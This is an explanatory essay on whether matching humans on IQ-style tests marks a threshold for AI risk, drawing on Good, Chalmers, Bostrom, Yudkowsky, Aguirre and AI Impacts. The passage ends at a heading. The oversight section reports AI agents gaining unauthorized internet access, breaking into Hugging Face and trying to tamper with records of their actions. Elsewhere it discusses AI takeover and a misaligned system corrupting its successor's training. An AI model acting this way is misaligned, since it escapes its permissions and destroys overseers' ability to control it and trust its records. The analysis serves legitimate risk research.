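# Human Parity on IQ-Style Tests as a Threshold for AI Risk

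## IQ scores, human level and what a risk threshold is

Human parity on IQ-style tests is the point at which an artificial intelligence (AI) system does as well as the average person on tests that psychologists designed to measure human intelligence. Leading AI models have already passed it on many such tests, and people who study the risks of AI disagree about whether that matters. Some think the nature of the danger changes once machines match people, while others think the scores have little bearing on the harm a system could do. They disagree partly about facts and partly about what the terms mean. An IQ ranks a person against other people, so it is an odd measure to apply to a machine. "Human level" has several very different meanings, and "threshold" can refer either to a point where something in the world actually changes or to a limit that someone has chosen.

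### From raw score to IQ

An IQ begins as a count of right answers, the raw score. On its own the count means nothing, since 16 right answers could be brilliant on one test and poor on another. So the test's publisher first gives it to a norm sample, a group of people who resemble the wider population, and then reads every later test-taker's raw score against that group. The result is a number called z, the distance from the group's average in standard deviations (a standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average). The last step only changes the units:

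IQ = 100 + 15z

Someone exactly at the average has a z of 0 and an IQ of 100. In practice, publishers find what share of the norm sample a person outscored, then look up the z that has the same share of a bell curve below it. For example, a person at the 77th percentile, who outscored 77 people in 100, has a z of about 0.74. Multiplying that by 15 gives about 11, so the person's IQ is 111.

Pearson's *WAIS-5 Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale Fifth Edition Score Report* (2024) is a sample report for an imaginary 70-year-old woman who took one of the best-known professional IQ tests. Her scores on seven subtests add up to 82, which converts to a full-scale IQ of 111. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 106 to 116, so even a test carefully given by an examiner measures IQ only to within about five points either way.

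The same report shows how much a score depends on the comparison group. The woman's raw score on the matrix puzzles was 16. Among people her own age, that earns a scaled score of 12, on a scale where 10 is average, and puts her at the 75th percentile. Against people aged 20 to 34, the same 16 earns a 9, which is below average. An AI model has no age, so anyone who gives it an IQ has to decide which people to compare it with. The average also changes over time. Through the 20th century, people who took older tests usually scored well above 100, and publishers had to test new samples to reset the average to 100.

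High scores have a further weakness, which is that hardly anyone stands behind them. The norm sample for the current Wechsler scale has 2,020 people, according to Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025). If scores follow the bell curve, a sample of that size should contain roughly these numbers of high scorers:

| IQ | z | People above it | Expected in a sample of 2,020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 1 in 6 | 320 |
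| 130 | 2 | 1 in 44 | 46 |
| 145 | 3 | 1 in 741 | 3 |
| 160 | 4 | 1 in 31,600 | 0.06 |

Three people are too few to distinguish an IQ of 150 from one of 155. The actual comparison groups are even smaller than the table suggests, because the publisher compares people within age bands, and each band includes only some of the 2,020 people. Scores above about 145 are mostly extrapolated from the assumed shape of the curve. Saying that an AI model has an IQ of 160 implies that it would outscore all but one in 31,600 people, but nobody has tested it against that many.

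IQ scores rank people against each other rather than measuring amounts of ability. The steps from 100 to 115 and from 145 to 160 are equal distances along a bell curve of people, but they aren't necessarily equal gains in ability. Beyond the best human there is nobody left to rank against, so IQ is a poor measure of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work.

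### The general factor, and why one puzzle test can stand in for many

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look nothing alike. *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g* ranks this observation among the most replicated in psychology, and the case for describing a person's mind with a single number rests on it. Clearer Thinking, a nonprofit that makes reasoning tools, checked it on 3,691 people and 62 tasks, which ranged from vocabulary and mathematics to riddles, reaction time and mentally rotating objects. Nearly every task correlated positively with nearly every other. A single weighted average of all the tasks, chosen to account for as much of the variation between people as possible, accounted for about 45 percent of it. Psychologists call the statistical factor behind such results the general factor,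 or g, and treat IQ as an estimate of it.

Explaining 45 percent of the variation is a lot for one number, but more than half remains unexplained. Two people with the same IQ can have quite different strengths. Pearson's imaginary examinee scored 124 for verbal comprehension and 97 for working memory. At most one person in 20 has a gap that large, and her overall score of 111 does not show it.

Psychologists disagree about what g is. Charles Spearman, who first described the pattern, thought it reflected a kind of mental energy, and later psychologists have proposed mental speed instead. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* reviews another account, the "sampling" view, which doesn't require a single underlying ability. On this view, any two tests draw on some of the same basic processes, and that overlap is enough to make their scores rise and fall together. If each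 test could measure only one process, the correlations would disappear. If the sampling view is right, g comes from the particular processes people use to answer test questions, and a machine that solves the same questions by other means need not show the same pattern.

The general factor also explains why a short test can stand in for a long one. A full battery such as the Wechsler scale has 20 subtests in five domains (verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed) and takes 45 to 60 minutes for the main scores. Only one of the 20 subtests uses matrix puzzles, but some other tests consist entirely of them. Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices has 36, each a three-by-three grid of shapes with one piece missing and eight options for filling it. *Creativity measured by divergent thinking is associated with two axes of autistic characteristics*,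 a psychology study, used Raven's test as a quick measure of general intelligence on the grounds that it is among the purest measures of the general factor.

Mensa Norway's *IQ Test*, a free online test of the kind often used to give AI models IQ scores, has 35 visual puzzles worth one point each and a 25-minute time limit. Mensa Norway warns that it does not replace a professional test. It reports scores only between 85 and 145, so someone who solves every puzzle scores 145 even if they could have solved harder ones. The 60-point range covers at most 35 right answers, so each adds nearly two IQ points on average.

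Inferring general ability from a matrix score is reasonable for people, because someone who is good at matrix puzzles is probably decent at other mental tasks. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) states the underlying assumption that a person's overall score reflects adequate ability across reasoning, memory, perception and other faculties, and that an extreme deficit in any of them usually causes serious impairment. AI systems can be far above human level in some areas and far below it in others, so a high matrix score shows that a system is good at matrix puzzles, but claims about its other abilities need separate evidence.

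### What "human level" can mean

The least demanding standard is the average adult, which is what an IQ of 100 denotes. A second standard is based on work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, adopted a 2014 definition by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which a machine reaches high level when it can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. "Typical human" could mean a typical member of each profession or a typical person. If it means a typical person, the standard is very low in the jobs where skill matters most, such as surgery, because a typical person would do them badly.

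*A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets a higher standard, that of a well-educated adult. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across a broad range of cognitive work, and it has no agreed test. The paper proposes one, adapted from the test batteries that psychologists use on people. It covers ten broad abilities from the leading model of human cognition, which places g at the top, broad abilities such as memory and fluid reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Each of the ten makes up 10 percent of the score, and only a system that scores 100 percent counts as AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares definitions of AGI, notes that the systems of 2024 and 2025 fell short because they were strong on knowledge but badly deficient elsewhere, above all in storing long-term memories. It also points out that the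 standard leaves out autonomous action. A system could therefore meet the standard while only responding to prompts, which matters to anyone using the score to judge danger.

A higher standard is to match the best expert in a field. Chess programs did this in chess long ago, but they cannot do anything else. The highest standard covers the full range of human tasks. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a survey of AI researchers published in 2022, defined human-level machine intelligence as the point when machines can accomplish every or almost every task that humans can, which is more than any individual person can do.

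These definitions differ in how good a system must be and how wide its abilities must be. In *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, George Musser illustrates the difference by describing a pocket calculator as superhuman but narrow and the first large language models as general but barely articulate. An IQ-style test measures how good a system is at a narrow set of tasks. In people, the general factor, g, links performance on those tasks to a wide range of other abilities.

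Human parity can also be defined precisely enough to forecast. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016), posted on the forecasting platform Metaculus in December 2016, defines it by a test. Three expert interviewers spend two hours sending the same questions to a machine and to three graduate students, one each in physics, mathematics and computer science, all from top-25 research universities. Participants may use the internet but may not consult other people. A disinterested third party marks the answers without knowing whose they are. The machine achieves parity if it outscores at least two of the three students. By late 2025, the combined forecast of about 2,800 people gave a 96 percent chance that a machine would do this before 2040.

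Most adults would lose to those students, so the exam sets a bar far above an IQ of 100. It is also harder than a fixed set of visual puzzles because the interviewers choose their own questions and the rules require them to favor the humans, which encourages them to look for the machine's weak spots. A model could beat the human average on every existing matrix test and still fail the exam. But two hours of questions cannot show whether a system can carry out a project over several weeks.

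Other Metaculus questions suggest how much the forecast date depends on the definition. In 2026, the median forecast was September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI and November 2030 for the first general AI. Metaculus also has a question on when an AI will first score above 130 on an IQ test outside its training data. The median date listed was August 30, 2026, when only 12 people had answered.

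### Cause, predictor or trigger

Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A risk threshold can mean a level on some measure at which danger rises, at which somebody predicts it will rise, or at which people have agreed to act. These are separate claims, and people arguing about human parity often switch between them.

A threshold can be a point where crossing it causes a sudden change, as when water reaches its freezing point. For AI, this would mean that danger jumps when a system matches people, and because it matches them. Anyone who claims this has to identify a mechanism that starts near human level, and explain why going from an IQ of 95 to 105 should add more danger than going from 115 to 125. The mechanism also has to start at the same standard of human performance that the threshold uses. If the danger starts when AI can do the work of a top researcher, then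 matching the average adult on puzzles is the wrong threshold.

A threshold can also be a predictor, as with blood pressure. No particular reading sets off a heart attack, but doctors monitor blood pressure because heart attacks become more common as it rises. Human parity on IQ-style tests could likewise be a predictor without any sudden jump at parity. It would only need to arrive at about the same time as dangerous capabilities, which are specific abilities that could cause severe harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The claim fails if those abilities appear well before parity or long after it, or if a simple measure such as a model's release date predicts them just as well.

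If the threshold is meant as a trigger, the claim is that companies or governments should agree to act, for example by pausing or adding safeguards, when a model reaches a stated score. A speed limit works the same way, since drivers and police need a posted number even though nothing in physics changes at it. A good trigger has to come early enough to leave time to act, and it should be hard to game. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that different evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict on the same model. A line can meet these conditions even if it is arbitrary, but not if nobody can reliably measure when a model reaches it, however real the danger.

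AI companies already use triggers of this type, though for particular capabilities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls them capability thresholds, meaning levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safety measures. According to the paper, they are popular because a model's capabilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses. These thresholds therefore use capability as a proxy for risk. An IQ threshold would add a second proxy by using a test score in place of the capability, and each proxy can fail to track the actual risk.

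People in the field hold four positions on whether human-level ability is a meaningful threshold for risk. Some think matching humans is a turning point, because AI can then replace the people whose abilities had determined how fast things happened, including those who build AI. Others think danger grows with ability along the whole scale and nothing special happens at the human level. The AGI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser, "The human level is an arbitrary point." A third group would set general scores aside and watch for the particular capabilities that could do severe harm, however capable the system is in other areas. A fourth group doubts that intelligence is the main constraint, since a would-be attacker also needs materials, access, money and time, which a more intelligent machine does not automatically supply.

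## The case that matching humans is a turning point

People currently direct AI research, which limits how fast AI improves. Companies and governments also need people to carry out their decisions, and AI developers need people to check what their systems produce. Those who see human parity as a turning point argue that machines able to do the same work would loosen all of these limits. The argument about research is the oldest. Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", as Muehlhauser recounts in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012). One of Turing's wartime colleagues later proposed how this could happen.

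### Good's argument from machine design

The mathematician Irving John Good had been chief statistician in Turing's code-breaking team. Writers usually date his argument to 1965, and it appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). With the unstated steps filled in, it goes like this:

1. An ultraintelligent machine would be far better than the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.
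2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, so it could design a machine better than itself.
5. That machine could design a better one in turn, and so on. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

Step 1 is only a definition, so the argument doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. Good believed it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He was wrong about the date, but the argument doesn't depend on when the machine is built.

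Human level becomes relevant at step 4 because humans build AI. A machine that is worse at design than its designers can save them time, but their ability still limits what gets built. That limit disappears once a machine can design better than they can, which is a real reason to treat human level as special. But the relevant level is that of the world's best machine designers. The average person cannot design an AI system at all, so a machine that only matched the average person at design would contribute nothing.

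Good had set a lower threshold in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), where a machine had to match a gifted human but not far surpass everyone. He imagined a machine with the latent intelligence of a "baby Newton". People would educate it, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a much larger and more economical machine. Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he thought the odds were against it.

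### Chalmers's reconstruction

The philosopher David Chalmers restated the argument so that opponents would have to say which premise they reject. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defines three levels. "AI" is a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

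1. There will be AI.
2. If there is AI, there will soon be AI+.
3. If there is AI+, there will soon be AI++.
4. So there will be AI++.

"Soon" means within decades, and every premise assumes that no disaster, lack of interest or deliberate ban gets in the way.

Chalmers uses the average human only to define AI. To get from AI to AI+, he assumes that developers will have reached AI by an "extendible" method, meaning one they can easily improve. He points out that having children also produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. He expected machine learning to be extendible because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and they have since done both with great success. People can make these improvements themselves, so on Chalmers's account nothing new starts to happen when AI passes the average human.

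The new mechanism starts at premise 3, where machines take over the design work. It depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: a more intelligent system must be better at designing intelligent systems by at least the same proportion. If every generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, then after 50 generations capability has grown more than a hundredfold. If the gains halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5, growth stalls at about 21 percent above the starting point. (IQ scores cannot settle which of these happens, since they are only rankings.)

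Feedback loops of this kind often die out, because most inventions speed up research once, by a fixed amount. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of the photocopier. The first successful plain-paper model, from 1959, surely helped Xerox's staff develop the next one, but photocopiers did not improve explosively.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express the condition for an explosion as a number, r, which compares growth in research labour with the rising difficulty of finding improvements. Progress accelerates if AI has taken over all of AI research and r is above 1, but fades if r is below 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but the ranges for two of the three extend below 1. The estimates also leave out other obstacles,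 such as a shortage of computing power for experiments.

Chalmers considers the possibility that there is no single thing called intelligence. He says the argument for an intelligence explosion still holds if some narrower ability reinforces itself in the same way. For example, better programmers may build systems that are even better at programming. The explosion would then spread to any other abilities that improve along with programming. He also notes that a system well below human level could in principle start the process by improving itself.

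These premises don't imply that an explosion would do harm. Good believed that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. But he called it the last invention people need ever make only on the condition that it is "docile enough" to tell us how to control it. Nick Bostrom quotes this condition in *Superintelligence* (excerpt on Bookmate). The case for danger needs the further premise that people could not adapt or keep control at that speed. In support of this premise, Chan and colleagues argue that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them out one at a time.

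### Copies and speed

A human expert takes decades to train and cannot be copied, but developers can run as many copies of an AI system as their computers allow. If each copy matches an expert, the copies together far exceed any human team.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large the collection could be. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one). In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. A tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, while leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as current models. If it cost a thousand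 times more, the central figure would be 20,000, still more researchers than these companies have.

Speed adds to the advantage. Chalmers quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version of the argument, in which computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are computer programs, the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so the infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits would stop the process well before the series was complete. Even so, software researchers who think faster need less calendar time for the same amount of thinking. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre adds that AI systems don't tire, can communicate at machine speed, and can pass whatever one copy learns to all the others.

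Greater numbers do not always make up for lower ability, though. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the strongest chess player, won a game against "the world", a team of tens of thousands of people with four world-class players suggesting moves. Millions of copies of an average adult could answer phones or run scams on a huge scale, but they might never have the idea that one excellent researcher would have. The copying argument therefore applies to research only if each copy has close to expert ability.

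MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid this difficulty by defining parity for the total. In their definition, AI reaches parity when it contributes as much to research as a doubling of the number of human researchers would. From the trends of early 2025, they estimate that AI research effort would then be growing at least 25-fold a year, because models become about 10 times more efficient and the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent. Setting human effort at 100 in the year of parity, those growth rates give:

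| Year | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth in total over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two years before parity | 92 | 0.2 | 93 | 4 percent |
| One year before | 96 | 4 | 100 | 8 percent |
| Parity | 100 | 100 | 200 | 2-fold |
| One year after | 104 | 2,500 | 2,604 | 13-fold |

AI effort grows at the same rate in every row. The total starts growing much faster because AI's share of it rises from negligible to nearly all within about two years. This is probably the clearest sense in which parity could be a turning point, since it requires no sudden change in the machines. It does assume that the trends hold and that extra research effort produces results. Measurements are needed to determine whether AI is in fact speeding up research.

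### Labour as a check on power

Rulers and company owners depend on people who can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can disobey an order, officials can leak a plan, and employees can strike or resign. If machines can do these jobs, whoever controls the machines needs less human cooperation. Chan and colleagues warn that automating key state functions could reduce the support needed to seize or consolidate power. Aguirre argues that companies are spending so much on AGI because it could replace workers one for one, whereas less capable tools only make workers more productive.

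This danger depends on machines being obedient, so progress in making AI do what its controllers want would make it worse. It could arise without an intelligence explosion or a machine cleverer than its owner. This argument also comes closer than the others to making the ordinary person the relevant standard, because most of the people whose refusal matters are ordinary soldiers, clerks and engineers.

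Even here, parity is only a rough marker. A ruler might prefer a machine that does the job somewhat worse than a person but never disobeys, so the danger could begin below human level. Replacing soldiers and police would also require robots, because some of their work is physical. Workers would lose leverage gradually, one occupation at a time. If rival groups have AI of similar quality, some of the old checks between them may survive.

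### When overseers can no longer judge the work

Someone who knows a job better than the worker can find mistakes by reading the work, but someone who knows it less well has to rely on results, the worker's track record or another expert. Aguirre describes a chief executive who has to use an AI adviser because competitors are using them to make faster and better decisions. The adviser's recommendations keep turning out well, and eventually the executive understands little of how the company reaches its goals and only approves what the AI recommends.

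In AI research, the problem could compound. Chan and colleagues argue that as people do less of the work, they lose the expertise to notice when something is wrong. AI systems could check each other, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could then corrupt its successor's training.

However, checking work is often easier than doing it. Many people can follow a proof they could never have found, and a programmer can test code without being able to write it. Human oversight can therefore last well beyond human parity where results are easy to check, but it can fail earlier where results are slow or ambiguous, as with a ten-year business strategy.

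Oversight can also fail because there is too much to watch. In 2026 OpenAI set roughly 1,200 AI agents to work separately on cybersecurity tests. But they coordinated through a makeshift message board, gained unauthorized access to the internet, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their actions. AI had not yet surpassed its overseers at everything. Even GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, according to Chan and colleagues.

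### Aguirre's line

In response to these worries, Aguirre proposes stopping short of systems that combine high autonomy (acting without supervision), high generality (handling many kinds of task) and high intelligence (doing those tasks well). He rejects "human level" as a standard on its own because people differ so much at any given task and AI's abilities are so uneven.

Aguirre picks the combination because a system that lacks any one of the three properties leaves people with a role. AlphaGo beat the best human players at Go but can do nothing else. A highly capable general system that only answers questions leaves the decisions to whoever asked. A general assistant that acts by itself but isn't very capable makes mistakes that people can catch. A system with all three properties can take over a whole job, including the planning, without human involvement. Until now only humans have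 combined all three, and Aguirre thinks the combination would let machines replace people wholesale.

He defines "full" AGI as AI that performs essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts. In March 2025, he thought that AI at the average human level already existed and that society had absorbed it fairly smoothly, as a sort of clever but limited temporary worker.

Aguirre also concedes that AI at human or even expert level might be manageable, even if it acted autonomously, because the world already contains many very clever people who are more or less manageable. But he argues that "we won't get to stay at roughly human level." Competition between developers, competition between users and AI's ability to improve itself would all push AI further, to systems that he believes nobody could control. He therefore treats human level mainly as the last good point to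 stop before AI becomes dangerous.

He proposes to enforce the line with legal caps on computing power of 10^27 arithmetic operations in total for a model and 10^20 per second when it runs. Developers of systems with all three properties would be liable for any harm their systems caused, even if the developers had not been careless. Those whose systems lacked one of the three could qualify for lighter rules. A licensing system would follow.

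The caps are easy to measure, but they don't compare AI with people. Aguirre accepts that computing power is only a rough proxy for risk, and that the caps may have to come down as algorithms improve. The three-part test is closer to what worries him but harder to apply. Each property comes in degrees, and he notes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others. Developers can also turn a passive language model into an agent by adding fairly simple software around it.

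### What kind of parity each argument needs

The arguments rely on different human standards, and an IQ-style test would reveal little about most of them.

| Argument | Whom AI must match or beat | At what | What an IQ-type score would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | The best AI researchers | AI research | Little: puzzles test only part of the skill |
| Copying, for research | Expert researchers | Research | Little, for the same reason |
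| Labour as a check | Ordinary workers | Most jobs an owner or ruler depends on | Something about reasoning, nothing about obedience or reliability |
| Failing oversight | Whoever checks the work | Any one field | Little: the field's own tests are better |
| Aguirre's line | Top experts | Nearly all cognitive tasks | Part of one property out of three |

Only Aguirre's line requires parity at nearly everything, although the labour argument comes close. The intelligence explosion requires parity only at AI research, but that covers a broad range of work. Researchers choose between directions, coordinate with other teams and wait days for experiments to finish. If AI could do all of this except one essential part, people would still have to do that part, and their speed would limit the pace of research.

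An obvious objection to using IQ scores is that Good's argument begins when a machine surpasses people at designing machines, which matrix puzzles don't test. A model could score 100, or even 140, on the puzzles without being anywhere near that point, and a model that is brilliant at designing AI could still do poorly on them.

The best reply is that the whole range of human ability may be narrow compared with the distance AI has already covered. In 1962, Good guessed that going from a machine with a small lizard's latent intelligence to one with a baby's would multiply the cost many times, but that going on to a baby Newton's would add only a "small percentage" more. If he was right, AI that matches the average person will soon match the best. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) likewise thought that human-level AI might lead "fairly rapidly" to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. There is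 some evidence that AI can cross the human range quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that GPT-4 did barely better than guessing on a set of PhD-level science questions, and that 18 months later the best models outscored PhD-level experts.

The reply works if AI's abilities rise together, because average parity is then a useful warning that expert parity is near, even though it causes nothing itself. But AI's abilities are uneven, so a warning based on one can come much too early or too late for another. A general milestone can also mislead. In July 2025, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?*, published by the Washington think tank Brookings, advised that protective measures would become necessary as AI approached general human intelligence. The article argued that there was plenty of time, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close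 to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. By August 2026, AI was completing 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision, according to company figures cited by Chan and colleagues.

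## The case that human level is one point on a longer scale

Like Good, the philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks the range of human ability is narrow. So does Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They think the scale of ability extends far above human level, and that the worst danger lies there. The first key point in MIRI's statement *The Problem* is that there is no ceiling at human-level capabilities. MIRI expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's methods, so it cares much less about when AI matches people than about what comes afterwards.

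Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, make the same point in *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that their case doesn't depend on whether ChatGPT is "really" human-level. It depends only on broader claims, such as that AI will at some point surpass humans and that powerful AIs will probably have goals of their own.

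It is less clear how far above human level the danger starts. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) of the research group AI Impacts sets out the standard argument for catastrophe in order to look for holes in it. As she describes it, AI could destroy humanity rapidly by becoming exceptionally intelligent, but it could also do so if highly destructive ideas are available to minds only mildly beyond ours. If such ideas exist, the danger begins just above the level of the best humans, and an AI matching the best humans would be a useful warning.

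### Mice, chimps and Einstein

In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, now on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that the range of human intelligence is small. People usually picture intelligence as a line from the "village idiot" to Einstein, because those are the minds they deal with. He thinks the line should also include mice, chimps and every machine that someone could build. On that longer line, the village idiot and Einstein are at almost the same point. Their brains have the same parts, and any genetic differences between them are minor adjustments, whereas a chimp's brain has a different design.

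An AI that improved steadily past the mouse and the chimp would look stupid to observers the whole way, because it couldn't hold a conversation or write a scientific paper. Then it would cross the narrow human range and pass Einstein. In a passage that Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky imagines this crossing taking about a month. Bostrom likewise writes that getting a machine to the village idiot's level will almost certainly take longer than getting it from there to well beyond any human.

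Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, saw Yudkowsky's diagram at a conference in 2006 and said Einstein should be far to the right. The two may have had different quantities in mind. Yudkowsky was comparing brain designs, but Hofstadter's version looks more natural if the scale measures what people achieve. Even writers who worry about a sudden takeoff sometimes put Einstein far above ordinary people. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) uses an invented IQ-like scale, with a warning in capitals that IQ doesn't work like this. It puts rats at 10, chimps at 30, the village idiot at 60, average people at 100 and Einstein at 200. An AI that gained points at a steady rate would spend most of its climb from rat to Einstein inside the human range, because the village idiot is 50 points above the rat and Einstein is another 140 points up.

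AI Impacts thinks the similarity between human brains doesn't show that the range of human intelligence is small. Its article *Making or breaking a thinking machine* puts the argument as strongly as Yudkowsky does ("It will be superhuman before you notice it's nearly human") and then calls the reasoning wrong. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* explains why more fully. Every generation is born with new harmful mutations, and if some of them lower intelligence, people will differ in intelligence however hard the brain is to improve. Breaking a random part of a machine makes it worse, but that doesn't mean the machine was easy to design or that adding a random part would improve it. In the extreme case, a brain-dead person's brain often has nearly the same architecture as a living person's, yet nobody would conclude that the last step to a working mind is small. Runners' bodies are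 also nearly identical in design, but the fastest people run a mile about four times as fast as mediocre runners.

This objection removes the main support for Yudkowsky's picture but doesn't show that it is false. AI Impacts accepts that human variation is weak evidence either way about how fast machines will improve. How long past improvements in AI have taken is better evidence.

### An IQ of 6,455

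Bostrom doesn't think IQ can measure the part of the scale he worries about. In *Superintelligence* he argues that we would learn almost nothing from establishing that a future AI had an IQ of 6,455.

An IQ of 6,455 is hard to interpret, partly because IQ ranks people and there are far too few people for such a rank. The score is about 424 standard deviations above the average. A bell curve predicts that the highest IQ among 8 billion people is about 195. The same curve predicts that one person in N would score as high as 6,455, where N is a number with about 39,000 digits.

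Bostrom's own objection would apply even to a better formula. IQ scores are informative about people because researchers know what they correlate with. Someone with an IQ of 130 is more likely than someone with an IQ of 90 to excel at school and do well in a wide range of demanding jobs. No such correlations are known for a machine that scores 6,455, so nobody could infer from the score what the machine could do, or even whether it had the general intelligence of a normal adult. The system might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that solve test questions with superhuman efficiency and do little else.

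He has the same doubt about newer tests meant to cover machines as well as people, since we still wouldn't know what a superhuman score on them meant in practice. So he replaces the single number with a list of six tasks at which excellence would bring power: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, economically productive work and improving intelligence.

The same reasoning applies to an AI that scores 100, because researchers learned what that score predicts by studying people. It also raises a problem for Bostrom's diagram, which puts mouse, chimp, village idiot and Einstein on one line without specifying what the line measures.

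### What Bostrom expects near human level

Bostrom does not claim that progress will keep the same pace all the way up. He writes the speed of improvement as a fraction:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Nick Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence improves as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of skilled design work going into the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Progress speeds up if more skilled work goes in or if the system becomes easier to improve. Bostrom offers no units for either quantity, so the formula is only a way of organizing the question of how fast progress would be.

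He thinks the work could get easier at about human parity. His example is a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at a computer's speed. It might be roughly as capable as an adult overall, because its speed and memory make up for its ignorance. It then reads the whole Library of Congress within weeks and far surpasses any human. Language models developed in a different order, absorbing a large part of the internet's text during training, before they could reason well. They had therefore already made much of this gain by the time they reached human level.

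In Bostrom's account, the more important change comes at what he calls the crossover, where the system's own work starts to drive its improvement, as in Good's argument. He places the crossover above the human baseline, at a point that depends on how good AI is at improving AI. In one worked example, a project takes nine months to get from the baseline to the crossover and only three more to reach strong superintelligence.

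### Decades in board games, three years in image recognition

AI Impacts tested the small-range argument by looking up how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to that of the best humans. *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* (Grace, 2015) pointed out that chess programs spent about four decades beating better and better players. In 2020, Grace's group published more careful histories of several tasks.

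| Task | Beginner or untrained human | Best or near-best human | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | 49 |
| Draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| Image recognition | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, falls in between. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that AI took about twenty years to go from beginner to high professional level.

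AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the end date for chess using Elo ratings, which estimate strength from results against many opponents. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but winning one match doesn't prove that a machine is the stronger player overall. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and the highest human rating on record is 2882. The program Rybka passed that in 2006 with 2902. By July 2020 the best program had reached 3558.

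Those numbers also allow a rough check on whether progress changes at human level. Programs gained about 2,100 points in the 49 years up to 2006, or 43 a year. Over the next 14 years they gained another 656, or 47 a year. The early ratings are shaky, but the figures show no sign that progress sped up or stalled when programs passed the best human, which fits the view that nothing special happens at that level. This doesn't test Bostrom's crossover, though, because chess programs don't design their successors.

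The dates for draughts and Go also need some care. In draughts, the program Chinook drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 and took the title when he withdrew with cancer (AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts*, 2020). It was about as good as the best human, but not clearly better. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) gives no firm date for beginner level and relies on informed guesses that programs had passed it by 1987. AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in May 2017, and a version released that October beat the May version in 89 games out of 100.

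Image recognition has the weakest human baseline. The task is to name what a picture shows, with five guesses allowed. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020), five people connected with the project tried it, and their median score was 81 percent. A program beat that in 2012. The better of two people who had studied the categories set the high human standard at 94.9 percent, and a program reached 95.5 percent in 2015. Hardly anyone practices this task seriously. If people trained for it as they train for chess, the best of them might do much better, in which case programs would have taken longer than three years to cross the human range.

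### From school problems to open ones

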